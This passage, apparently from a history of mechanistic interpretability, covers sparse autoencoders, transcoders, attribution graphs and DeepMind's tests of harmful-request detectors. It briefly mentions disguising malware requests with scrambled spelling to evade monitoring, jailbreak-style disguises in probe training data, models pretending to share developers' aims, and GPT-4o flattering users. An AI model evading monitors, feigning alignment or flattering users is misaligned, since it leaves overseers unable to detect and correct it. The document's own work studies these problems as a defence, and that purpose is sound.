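If a single feature has strength s, leaving its latent off adds s² to the loss, and turning it on adds λ, whatever the latent's value. The loss is therefore lowest when the latent turns on only for s above √λ and then matches s exactly. Earlier SAEs had avoided penalizing the number of active latents because gradient descent cannot use that count directly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, worked around this with straight-through estimators, which supply an approximate gradient where the true one is missing or useless. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs gave more accurate reconstructions at a given sparsity than either Gated or TopK SAEs.

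### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of their experiments. To reduce this, the team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead. That left about 15 million working latents, more than Anthropic had in a dictionary twice the size.

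The OpenAI team also showed that the usual measure can overstate an SAE's quality. Researchers typically compare the damage from inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the model with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros. By this measure, OpenAI's SAE preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But setting the residual stream to zero ruins a model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The team preferred to compare GPT-4 with the SAE inserted to models trained with less compute. By that measure, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

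Good reconstruction with few active latents is not enough either. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation, making it perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible without explaining anything. They therefore added other tests, such as whether any single latent matched a known concept in 61 labelled datasets. SAEs with more latents generally did better, but larger language models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

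OpenAI released its code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. In August 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. Each of the earlier projects had concentrated on one layer of a commercial model that outsiders could not download. The Gemma models were smaller, but anyone could run them, compare layers and check a claim about a latent.

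### From latents back to circuits

A list of active latents does not explain how a model reaches an answer. Templeton and colleagues had seen this when they asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They removed the active latents one at a time and measured the effect on the answer, "Sacramento". The five with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. They were hard to find by activation alone, since the Lakers latent was the 70th most active and the California latent the 97th. The experiment identified plausible intermediate steps but could not show which step led to which, because the SAE covered only one layer.

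Connecting SAEs at different layers is awkward. An MLP lies between them, and because its neurons are non-linear, the effect of one latent on another changes with the input. A transcoder avoids this problem. Instead of rebuilding the activations it reads, it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Each latent detects a pattern before the MLP and adds a direction after it, so the latents stand in for the MLP's computation. If latent i adds the direction dᵢ and a later latent j looks for the pattern mⱼ, the direct connection between them is

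wᵢⱼ = mⱼ · dᵢ

which is the same for every input. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda had used transcoders in this way to trace circuits in 2024.

In March 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined transcoders with an idea from Anthropic's earlier crosscoders, which use one set of latents for several layers at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Write fₗ for the latents that read from layer l. The prediction for the MLP in layer 3 is then

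ŷ₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

where, for example, D₁₃ contains the directions that latents reading from layer 1 add at layer 3.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanation. Given the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them with latents in the first layer. On average, paths from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph can mislead, because the model itself may pass the information from layer to layer. In this example, it also leaves out the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another, which the ordinary transcoders showed.

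The method owed a lot to work outside Anthropic. Ameisen and colleagues say their procedure for building graphs is essentially Dunefsky's, extended to several layers. They used DeepMind's JumpReLU and thank Rajamanoharan for advice on implementing it. Anthropic's main additions were the cross-layer design, the application to a commercial model and an interface for exploring the results.

Training a cross-layer transcoder also takes less compute than the Claude 3 results might suggest, at least for small models. The team estimated that a version with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours. Outsiders have since built their own. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, uses one with about 2.5 million latents for Gemma 2 2B.

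### Replacement models and attribution graphs

The team calls a model whose MLPs have been swapped for a cross-layer transcoder a replacement model. With 10 million latents, the replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Errors build up from layer to layer, and a replacement that matches the original only about half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer.

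To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model in two ways. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer, as a fixed error term, and they keep the attention weights from the original model's run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The latents now influence one another linearly, and the input to a latent t is a simple sum over everything that feeds into it:

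inputₜ = Σₛ fₛwₛₜ

Here fₛ is the activation of an earlier latent s, and wₛₜ is the total strength of all the routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. Suppose a Dallas latent has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas latent. It contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the Texas latent's input. If everything else contributes 1.5, the total is 3.5, and the Texas latent fires if its threshold is below 3.5.

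An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between tokens, latents, error terms and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the latents and other nodes and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand.

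### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude might have worked out the state first or might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

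In the graph, Dallas latents activated Texas latents, while the word "capital" activated latents that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming latents together activated latents for saying "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the latents for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. They also replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

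This is good evidence that Claude uses the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence, because the team's interventions guarantee that certain direct effects between latents will match the graph. The real test is the effect on Claude's final answer. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues later found very similar two-step circuitry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It also notes that people had interpreted these graphs by hand, and proposes a way to automate the work.

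### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. One surprising success showed Claude planning rhymes in advance. When it was asked for a rhyming couplet, latents for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and changing those latents changed the line. The team found this kind of planning in about half the poems it examined.

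The method's most serious gap is that it takes attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends to one token and not another. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt", the attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction of "Sally", not the matching step that induction heads carry out. In a multiple-choice question, it shows Claude copying the letter of the right answer, but not how Claude identified that answer as right.

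Error terms can hide the computation too. When the team disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the team could not trace how Claude had recognised the request. This is a problem for monitoring, since people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write unusual prompts.

Feature splitting also carried over from SAEs. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. This is why they group latents by hand, which takes time and makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

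Finally, the replacement model may reach the right output through different computations from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside the original 18-layer model and its replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones. Lindsey and colleagues say a safety audit using this method would very likely miss important computations, and they expect other methods to replace it.

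### Casper's criticism

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher then at MIT, had already questioned whether this work was heading towards practical use. On 5 May 2024, just over two weeks before Anthropic published its Claude 3 results, Casper posted ten predictions about what the company's next SAE paper would do, each with a probability. After reading the paper, Casper judged that three had come true. For instance, the paper showed that SAEs could in principle do something useful, but it did not use them to find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could.

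Casper then gave the paper a score. A prediction with probability p added 1 − p if it came true and subtracted p if it did not. The total is the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of the probabilities:

3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper had therefore expected between three and four successes and counted three. A shortfall of less than one is weak evidence that the paper underperformed, especially since Casper decided what counted as a success. The accuracy of the forecasts is more impressive. Everything Casper had thought more likely than not happened, and none of the other outcomes did, so an outsider could predict both what the paper would achieve and what it would not.

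Casper's main complaint was that Anthropic's experiments, though praiseworthy, consisted largely of examples chosen because they worked. Casper thought that to show SAEs help engineers, the team would have to beat existing methods on a practical task. Casper also thought that statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" claimed more than the experiments supported, and that peer review might have caught this. Casper had begun to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability agenda served its public image more than safety. As an example of the harm, Casper cited a policy memo from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which asserted that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes.

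Some people who replied in the same discussion thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for the memo, since its researchers had repeatedly said that much remained to be done, and Olah had just said so in *The New York Times*. Casper largely accepted this, but still wanted researchers to write in a way that made such misuse harder. Another reply was that finding out whether SAEs scale is valuable in itself. Independent researchers could test how robust the latents were, but could not train an SAE on Claude.

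One person asked why steering did not count as a practical task. Casper answered that Anthropic had found latents first and then shown what they could do. A fairer test would choose a list of changes in advance and try to make them with SAEs and with rival methods, such as fine-tuning. Casper acknowledged that the resources each method needs would be hard to compare, because an SAE takes a lot of compute before anyone can use it.

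Casper disagreed with Templeton and colleagues about usefulness less than the tone suggests, since they had themselves said that they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety. The criticism about selected examples is only partly fair, because the paper also tested random latents, though only for how easy they were to describe and not for how they could be used. The criticism about baselines is right, because the paper compared its method with a simpler one only once, and gave the simpler method only a few examples to learn from.

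The circuit papers of March 2025 did not close this gap. Lindsey and colleagues argued that researchers using probes must first guess the mechanism, whereas a graph can reveal one that nobody expected. They thought their case studies had revealed such mechanisms, but they had not written down their guesses beforehand or run a blinded comparison. That month, Google DeepMind's team published the kind of contest Casper had asked for.

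## How the labs' methods spread to universities and independent researchers

Claude's weights are private, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the company's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet. Many researchers elsewhere still adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, described SAEs as the field's biggest bet. The labs encouraged this work by publishing their plans, releasing trained SAEs and hiring people who worked on them. But outsiders wrote much of the early software and contributed some of the ideas.

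### Monthly updates and open problems

In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Anthropic's team wrote that it was now concentrating on dictionary learning, one of the three approaches to resolving superposition that its toy-model paper had described. Readers of the updates therefore knew the team's plans five months before "Towards Monosemanticity" came out. The team also wrote that the directions it found sometimes looked meaningful, but nothing had persuaded the team that they were the "fundamental truth" of a model and not just a convenient way of looking at it.

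Later updates contained practical details that research papers often leave out. Anthropic's update of April 2024 gives default settings for training an SAE, including the learning rate, the number of steps (200,000) and the value of λ, which let other groups skip some of the trial and error. It also describes a change to the sparsity penalty, which became

λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction. Because the new penalty includes these lengths, the team no longer had to fix them all at one, as it had in 2023. The team considered this its most important change to the training setup since then.

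In spring 2024 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published a similar collection of notes, crediting Anthropic's "excellent monthly updates" as the inspiration. The team repeated Anthropic's request that readers treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic research on SAEs.

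DeepMind's researchers worked on Anthropic's questions and reported in Anthropic's format, and several of their notes tested Anthropic's suggestions. In its January 2024 update, Anthropic had proposed a remedy for dead latents called ghost grads, an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Anthropic found this significantly better than its earlier remedy, resampling, which restarts dead latents with new weights, but DeepMind found it worse. Multiplying the extra term by the share of latents that were dead made ghost grads competitive, but DeepMind's team saw no compelling reason to switch. By April, Anthropic had stopped using ghost grads. DeepMind's team also tried some of the improvements in Anthropic's February update and adopted only one, a setting of the training algorithm.

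Informal notes also make it harder to say who influenced whom. In the January update, Anthropic's researchers described early experiments with what others would soon call transcoders, and pointed out that these would make circuit analysis much easier. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published a paper on transcoders five months later. It is unclear from the dates whether they took up Anthropic's suggestion or had the idea independently.

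Anthropic's January update also lists open problems that the team wanted other researchers to pursue. Four involve toy models, and three of those concern superposition. One is to find a toy network that is similar to some part of a language model and demonstrably stores information without superposition. The team included it because it wanted alternatives to its own hypothesis. Even an outsider whose solution might have undermined Anthropic's agenda would have been working on a question that Anthropic had set.

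Nanda published a much longer list, of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, around the end of 2022. One reader turned it into a *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability*, so that people could find a suitable project and avoid duplicating each other's work. Nanda also gave a talk to an effective altruism audience, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, which he described as partly an advertisement for the list. The list did not cover SAEs, so it cannot explain why so many people turned to them a year later, but it may have prepared those people for the change by giving them practice with transformers, circuits and superposition.

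Academics adopted the vocabulary too. Michael Hanna, a doctoral student in Amsterdam, gave a practical reason in a proposal titled *Google PhD Fellowship*. Probing had a fairly standard procedure, but researchers had to design a new causal experiment on networks for each question, which put off non-specialists. Hanna argued that circuits, a concept he credits to Olah's 2020 paper, had filled the gap. This is good evidence of influence because Hanna names both the source of the concept and the reason for using it. Adoption of the term "mechanistic interpretability" is weaker evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many university researchers began using it to signal that they were part of the conversation, which they could do without changing their research.

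### Tools and released models

In late 2022 Conjecture summarised discussions among researchers from several organisations, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood. Software was a serious obstacle for students and independent researchers, because the standard machine-learning libraries run models quickly but don't make it easy to read or change activations partway through. Nanda had been developing EasyTransformer, later renamed TransformerLens, a library that made this easy.

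The researchers also wanted shared model systems, like biologists' fruit flies and mice. They hoped for open models in several sizes, with snapshots saved during training. A few models came to play this role. Redwood and the ACDC team used GPT-2 small, Cunningham's and Heap's teams used Pythia, and Chanin's used Gemma 2 2B. Results on these models are easy to compare and check, although they aren't the models that people most want to understand.

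More tools followed once SAEs caught on, and outside researchers did not depend on Anthropic for their software. Joseph Bloom, who had also worked on TransformerLens, led development of SAELens, a library for training SAEs. The website Neuronpedia lets people look up a latent and read the passages that activate it without writing any code. According to the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, its developers open-sourced the code and four terabytes of data in March 2025 and first collaborated with Anthropic that June.

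They did depend on the labs for large collections of trained SAEs. An SAE with m latents for a residual stream of n dimensions has about 2mn parameters, because the encoder and the decoder each contain m × n numbers. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and a stream of 3,584 dimensions. One dictionary of 131,072 latents for each layer would come to

42 × 2 × 131,072 × 3,584 ≈ 39 billion parameters

which is about four times as many as the model itself has. Training is expensive too. DeepMind reported that Gemma Scope, its free collection of SAEs, took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, or at least 6.3 × 10²² operations. An Nvidia H100 chip manages very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in this kind of work, so a single chip would need about five years.

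Using a trained SAE takes much less compute than training one, because researchers only have to run the model on some text and multiply the activations by the encoder's matrix. Groups without large compute budgets therefore tend to study the models, layers and dictionary sizes that others have chosen. They can test whether the latents mean what they seem to, but not whether another method would have done better with the same compute.

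Small groups could still train SAEs on small models. The largest dictionary that Leask's team trained for GPT-2 small has about 150 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small itself. Chanin and colleagues could also check hundreds of SAEs that others had released, which let them show that absorption was a general problem and not a fault in their own training.

The circuit-tracer library brought Anthropic's attribution graphs to outsiders in 2025. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that several libraries already helped people train SAEs and transcoders, but only one helped them connect latents into circuits. They left training out of their library because it is so expensive, so users download trained transcoders, such as DeepMind's for Gemma 2 2B, and the library traces which latents led to the model's next word. It works on models with 14 billion parameters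 and needs a single prompt, whereas earlier open-source tools worked on models of up to 2 billion and needed a whole dataset of examples. People can run it on Google's free Colab service or through Neuronpedia.

By default, circuit-tracer combines Anthropic's algorithm and display with TransformerLens, so its users inherit the limits of Anthropic's method as well as its strengths. This makes software a strong influence, since people can adopt a lab's definition of a circuit without comparing it with the alternatives. But the library appeared after DeepMind's March 2025 decision, so it did not contribute to the earlier rush to SAEs.

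### Jobs, training and money

In a recruitment notice in April 2024, Anthropic's team guessed that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. The team had 17 people, about a third of the total, and had hired ten of them in 2023. The estimate would have missed most students and the many people who worked on interpretability part-time. Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had grown to a couple of hundred people.

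Author lists show that some outside researchers went on to work with Anthropic. Hoagy Cunningham led the independent team that published an SAE paper in September 2023. By April 2024 Cunningham was helping to write the part of Anthropic's update that recommends other groups' work, and a month later co-authored the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. Subhash Kantamneni, first author of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study critical of SAEs, later joined Anthropic's research.

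| Researcher | Earlier work | Later affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Second author of Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits | Head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team |
| Arthur Conmy | First author of the 2023 ACDC paper | Google DeepMind |
| Hoagy Cunningham | First author of the independent SAE paper (2023) | Anthropic, by April 2024 |
| Jeff Wu | Last author of OpenAI's paper on SAEs for GPT-4 (2024) | Anthropic, by January 2025 |
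| Wes Gurnee | First author of a study of neurons in the Pythia models (2023) | Anthropic, by March 2025 |
| Subhash Kantamneni | First author of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) | Anthropic, by 2026 |

These moves carried ideas both into and out of the labs. Nanda took Anthropic's framework to independent research and then to DeepMind, while Cunningham and Gurnee brought outside experience to Anthropic. The moves also make lab work harder to separate from independent work, since a lab that hires the people who did the best independent work gets credit for what they do next. Anyone who wanted one of those 50 jobs had a reason to learn the labs' methods, though this is an inference, since no one has surveyed researchers about why they chose SAEs. Kantamneni's case suggests that criticizing the method did not disqualify people from being hired.

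Short training programmes brought in many of the newcomers. One argument for them, included in Conjecture's summary, is that advanced AI might arrive too soon for the field to wait for people to advance through academia. The summary describes neuroscientists, physicists and engineers as good recruits. Cunningham's SAE project came partly out of MATS, which had support from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. SAEs suit such programmes well because they need no labelled data, the software is ready to use, and any latent could lead to a small discovery.

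The labs set up programmes of their own. Hanna and Piotrowski built circuit-tracer in Anthropic's fellowship, working with two of the researchers who had developed attribution graphs. A student who had taken the idea of circuits from Olah's work thus helped write the software that others would use to apply Anthropic's latest version of it.

Students were very interested in mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who found that people about to start a PhD were most excited about it. They also mention student societies at elite universities that discussed it, along with the risk of human extinction, over free meals. Saphra and Wiegreffe joke that academics embraced the label because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

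Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, two of the charities that Saphra and Wiegreffe name as funders of researchers outside the labs, supported this research because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Many people at Anthropic had the same worry. If funders, students and Anthropic all wanted to understand dangerous models from the inside, some of their agreement on methods may come from that shared goal rather than from Anthropic's example.

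Other funders brought labs and universities together. By January 2025, Apollo Research had written *Open Problems*, a review of the field's unsolved problems, on behalf of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Only five of the review's 29 authors gave Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their employer. Sharkey and colleagues later published the review in a peer-reviewed journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

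Start-ups also gained influence over the field's direction. Goodfire, for example, joined Anthropic in organising "Interpretability: the next 5 years", an August 2025 meeting of academic and industry researchers.

### How much research there was by the end of 2024

Nobody has a reliable count of SAE research. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues made the best attempt in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the main archive of language-processing papers, found 194 distinct candidates, and kept the 138 that met their criteria. Of these, one dates from 2023, 18 date from 2024, and the other 119 are later.

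The total of 19 by the end of 2024 is certainly too low. Lamsiyah and colleagues date each study by the version they cite, so they count 2024 preprints that reached a conference in 2025, such as OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and Chanin's on absorption, under 2025. Their search concentrated on conference papers about language, so it would have missed most forum posts and studies of image models. They warn against reading their yearly totals as a growth curve.

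Another count covers mechanistic interpretability as a whole. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search of the publication database Scopus for that exact phrase found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The number grew fast from a tiny base, but it is a poor measure of the amount of research. It includes papers that use the term, whatever their method, and misses relevant papers that don't, so it rises when researchers relabel what they already do. It also misses much of the most important work, because Anthropic published its main papers on its own website.

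Saphra and Wiegreffe's list of eleven follow-ups to "Towards Monosemanticity" is not systematic either, but it covers the right period and links the work to a particular result. Together, these figures suggest that dozens of groups, rather than hundreds, had published on SAEs by the end of 2024, which was a lot for a field with perhaps 50 full-time jobs.

### Did outsiders defer to the labs?

The rush to SAEs might show that researchers deferred to prestigious labs, or that they recognised a good method.

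One reason to think researchers deferred to the labs is that much of the work, from Anthropic and independent researchers alike, bypassed peer review, so readers had to rely more on a team's reputation. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing interpretability research at all, for fear that it would speed up dangerous AI. Peer review would not necessarily have stopped the rush, though, since Cunningham's SAE paper went through it and appeared at a major conference in 2024.

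The neglect of older work is better evidence. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that a prominent paper on reading and controlling models' representations ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Other academics similarly complained that newcomers had reinvented existing methods. Popular guides to the field often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so their readers might never hear of anything earlier. For sparse coding alone, Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers by language researchers from 2018 to 2023.

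The older research was well known within language processing. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two leading language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2023, surveyed 138 researchers and read 556 papers by hand. They found that other language researchers cited interpretability work widely, built on it and considered it important for progress. Their data don't show whether anyone at Anthropic or on LessWrong had read this work, but they do show that it was influential enough to be noticed.

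By 2019, university researchers had learned from their troubles with probes to insist on suitable controls. SAE researchers ignored this work and had to learn a similar lesson themselves. It was January 2025 before Heap and colleagues tried the usual scores for latents on transformers of many sizes with random weights.

Some of the distance between the two communities was accidental. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many academics did not know the forums existed, while people on the forums may have taken the academics' absence for a lack of interest. Restrictive preprint rules, since dropped, also discouraged submissions to the language conferences. The BlackboxNLP workshop invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel in 2023 to improve relations, and circuit-tracer appeared there in 2025.

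One argument that SAEs spread on merit is that they took little compute to try on small models, had public instructions and code, and quickly produced latents that people could interpret and test. Outsiders had also arrived at SAEs before Anthropic published its famous results. In the May 2023 update, Tom Henighan and Olah explained that their worries about standard dictionary learning pointed towards the SAE design that Sharkey's team had explored, although they had found SAEs fragile and sensitive to settings. Sharkey's team had also commented on Anthropic's plans. Anthropic was learning from outsiders in this case, which is evidence against the idea that outsiders simply followed its lead.

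Outsiders also did not accept everything the labs claimed. Chanin's, Leask's and Heap's teams all published their critical studies within a year and a half of "Towards Monosemanticity". They would have had little reason to look for such faults if they had deferred to Anthropic's conclusions.

Researchers may still have deferred to Anthropic's choice of topic. Even the critics were working on SAEs, and the field put much of its effort into them before anyone had shown that they beat simpler methods on a practical task. The timing fits this explanation, since Yun's and Sharkey's teams had both published by the end of 2022, but the many follow-ups began only after Anthropic's paper. That paper contained better evidence than anything before it, which explains part of the response, but Anthropic's reputation probably explains much of the response's size.

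Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defended the field more broadly. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, wrote the essay for the meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. It replies to several kinds of sceptic:

- **Networks are too complex to understand.** Potts answers that people built these systems and can examine them completely, so they should be easier to study than living things, and biologists have not given up.
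- **Engineering needs results, not understanding.** Potts replies that deep theories always lead to new techniques in the end, as genetics did for epidemiologists.
- **Interpretability has not improved AI models.** Potts lists cases in which it has. The discovery of induction heads, for instance, helped researchers design better state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

The last example supports the case for merit, because a concept from Anthropic proved useful to people who were not trying to interpret models. But none of Potts's examples of improved models involves SAEs, so the essay defends interpretability in general better than it defends SAEs, the method most people had chosen.

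Potts conceded that interpretability had not yet produced a clear success for AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. To judge a model's risk today, Potts would rely mainly on teams trying to make it misbehave and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. Potts advised the field to achieve more practical successes and diversify away from AI safety.

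The field's dependence on the AI safety community also made it vulnerable. In October 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe raised the possibility that this community would turn away from mechanistic interpretability, and that the field would lose many of its researchers and some of its funding as a result. Five months later, one of the leading labs announced that it was deprioritizing SAEs.

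## Google DeepMind's tests against simpler methods and its 2025 decision

By early 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had designed two improved kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) and released more than 400 trained SAEs for free, but it had no direct way to tell how good they were. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described testing SAEs by putting them to practical use. A much simpler method did better, and the team announced that it would make basic SAE research a lower priority.

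### A task that does not mention interpretability

The DeepMind team thought current SAEs were far from finding a model's own set of concepts, and doubted that such a set exists. The team hoped, more modestly, that a rough account of a model might be enough to debug a strange failure or to notice that a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

The modest hope is easier to test. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will ever help with such difficult jobs, they should already make something new possible. The team therefore looked for a downstream task, one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs with a well-built version of the obvious alternative. Even if SAEs had only come close, the team would have taken it as a good sign, provided they worked in a substantially different way.

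Two earlier measures of success, reconstruction error and the accuracy of a latent's description, are defined in terms of the SAE itself, so a good score matters only to someone who already values SAEs. A company that wants to catch harmful requests cares how many it catches, whatever the method.

The drawback is that the result depends on the task as well as the method. Smith and colleagues admitted that they had started with a method and were looking for a problem to use it on. A failure might mean that SAEs were badly suited to the task they had picked, and one success might not carry over to other tasks. They wanted a task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about, and where SAEs might have an edge. They chose to train detectors that keep working out-of-distribution, on inputs unlike those in the training data.

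### Detecting harmful requests

The simpler method was a linear probe, which computes a score from an activation x:

score = w · x + b

The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so the probe has 3,585 adjustable numbers. That is enough to separate almost any labelling of a few thousand examples, even a meaningless one. Such a probe might therefore rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, and fail when those differences disappear. An SAE probe can use far fewer numbers, because it adds up only k chosen latents:

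score = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ + b

If the latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data. The team expected it to do no better than the linear probe on prompts like those it was trained on, but thought it might do better on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers trained the probes to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. The training data combined a public set of harmful requests with a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests using methods people use to get past a model's safety training, and wrote innocent requests that contained harmful-sounding text. The correct label depended on what the user wanted, not on whether the model would have complied. The dataset had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The out-of-distribution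 set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with disguises that were absent from the training data.

The team scored each probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simple meaning. Pick one harmful and one harmless prompt at random. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the harmful one the higher score:

AUROC = P(score of harmful prompt > score of harmless prompt)

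Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a harmful prompt with a harmless one, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out-of-distribution. No single latent from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's released collection of sparse autoencoders, could fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

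One possible explanation for the SAEs' weaker results was their training data. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat version of the model were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's replies from conversations. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. The two approaches worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the linear probe. After fine-tuning, the best single latent sometimes performed nearly as well as the probe. Other changes, including adding prompts from the probing task to the SAE's training data, made no clear difference.

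The researchers also tested whether the SAEs had lost relevant information by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the probe's score by less than 0.003 on familiar data. Out-of-distribution, the score fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. With the original SAE, the probe put about one pair in twenty in the wrong order, compared with about one in a thousand for the probe trained on the activations themselves. The limit on the number of latents cannot explain the loss, because this probe could use every dimension of the reconstruction.

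SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its training data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two training sets seemed to detect question marks, and the researchers found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, so the published scores somewhat understate what SAEs contributed.

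The same episode weakens the reasoning behind the experiment. An SAE can represent an accidental cue as neatly as a meaningful one, and a probe limited to a few latents will use a question-mark latent if that latent separates the training data. Having only a few readable inputs makes this mistake easier for a person to notice but does not prevent it.

### Probing on 113 datasets

One experiment on one concept could easily be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published a month earlier by researchers at MIT with Rajamanoharan and Nanda of DeepMind, covered 113 classification tasks, including recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

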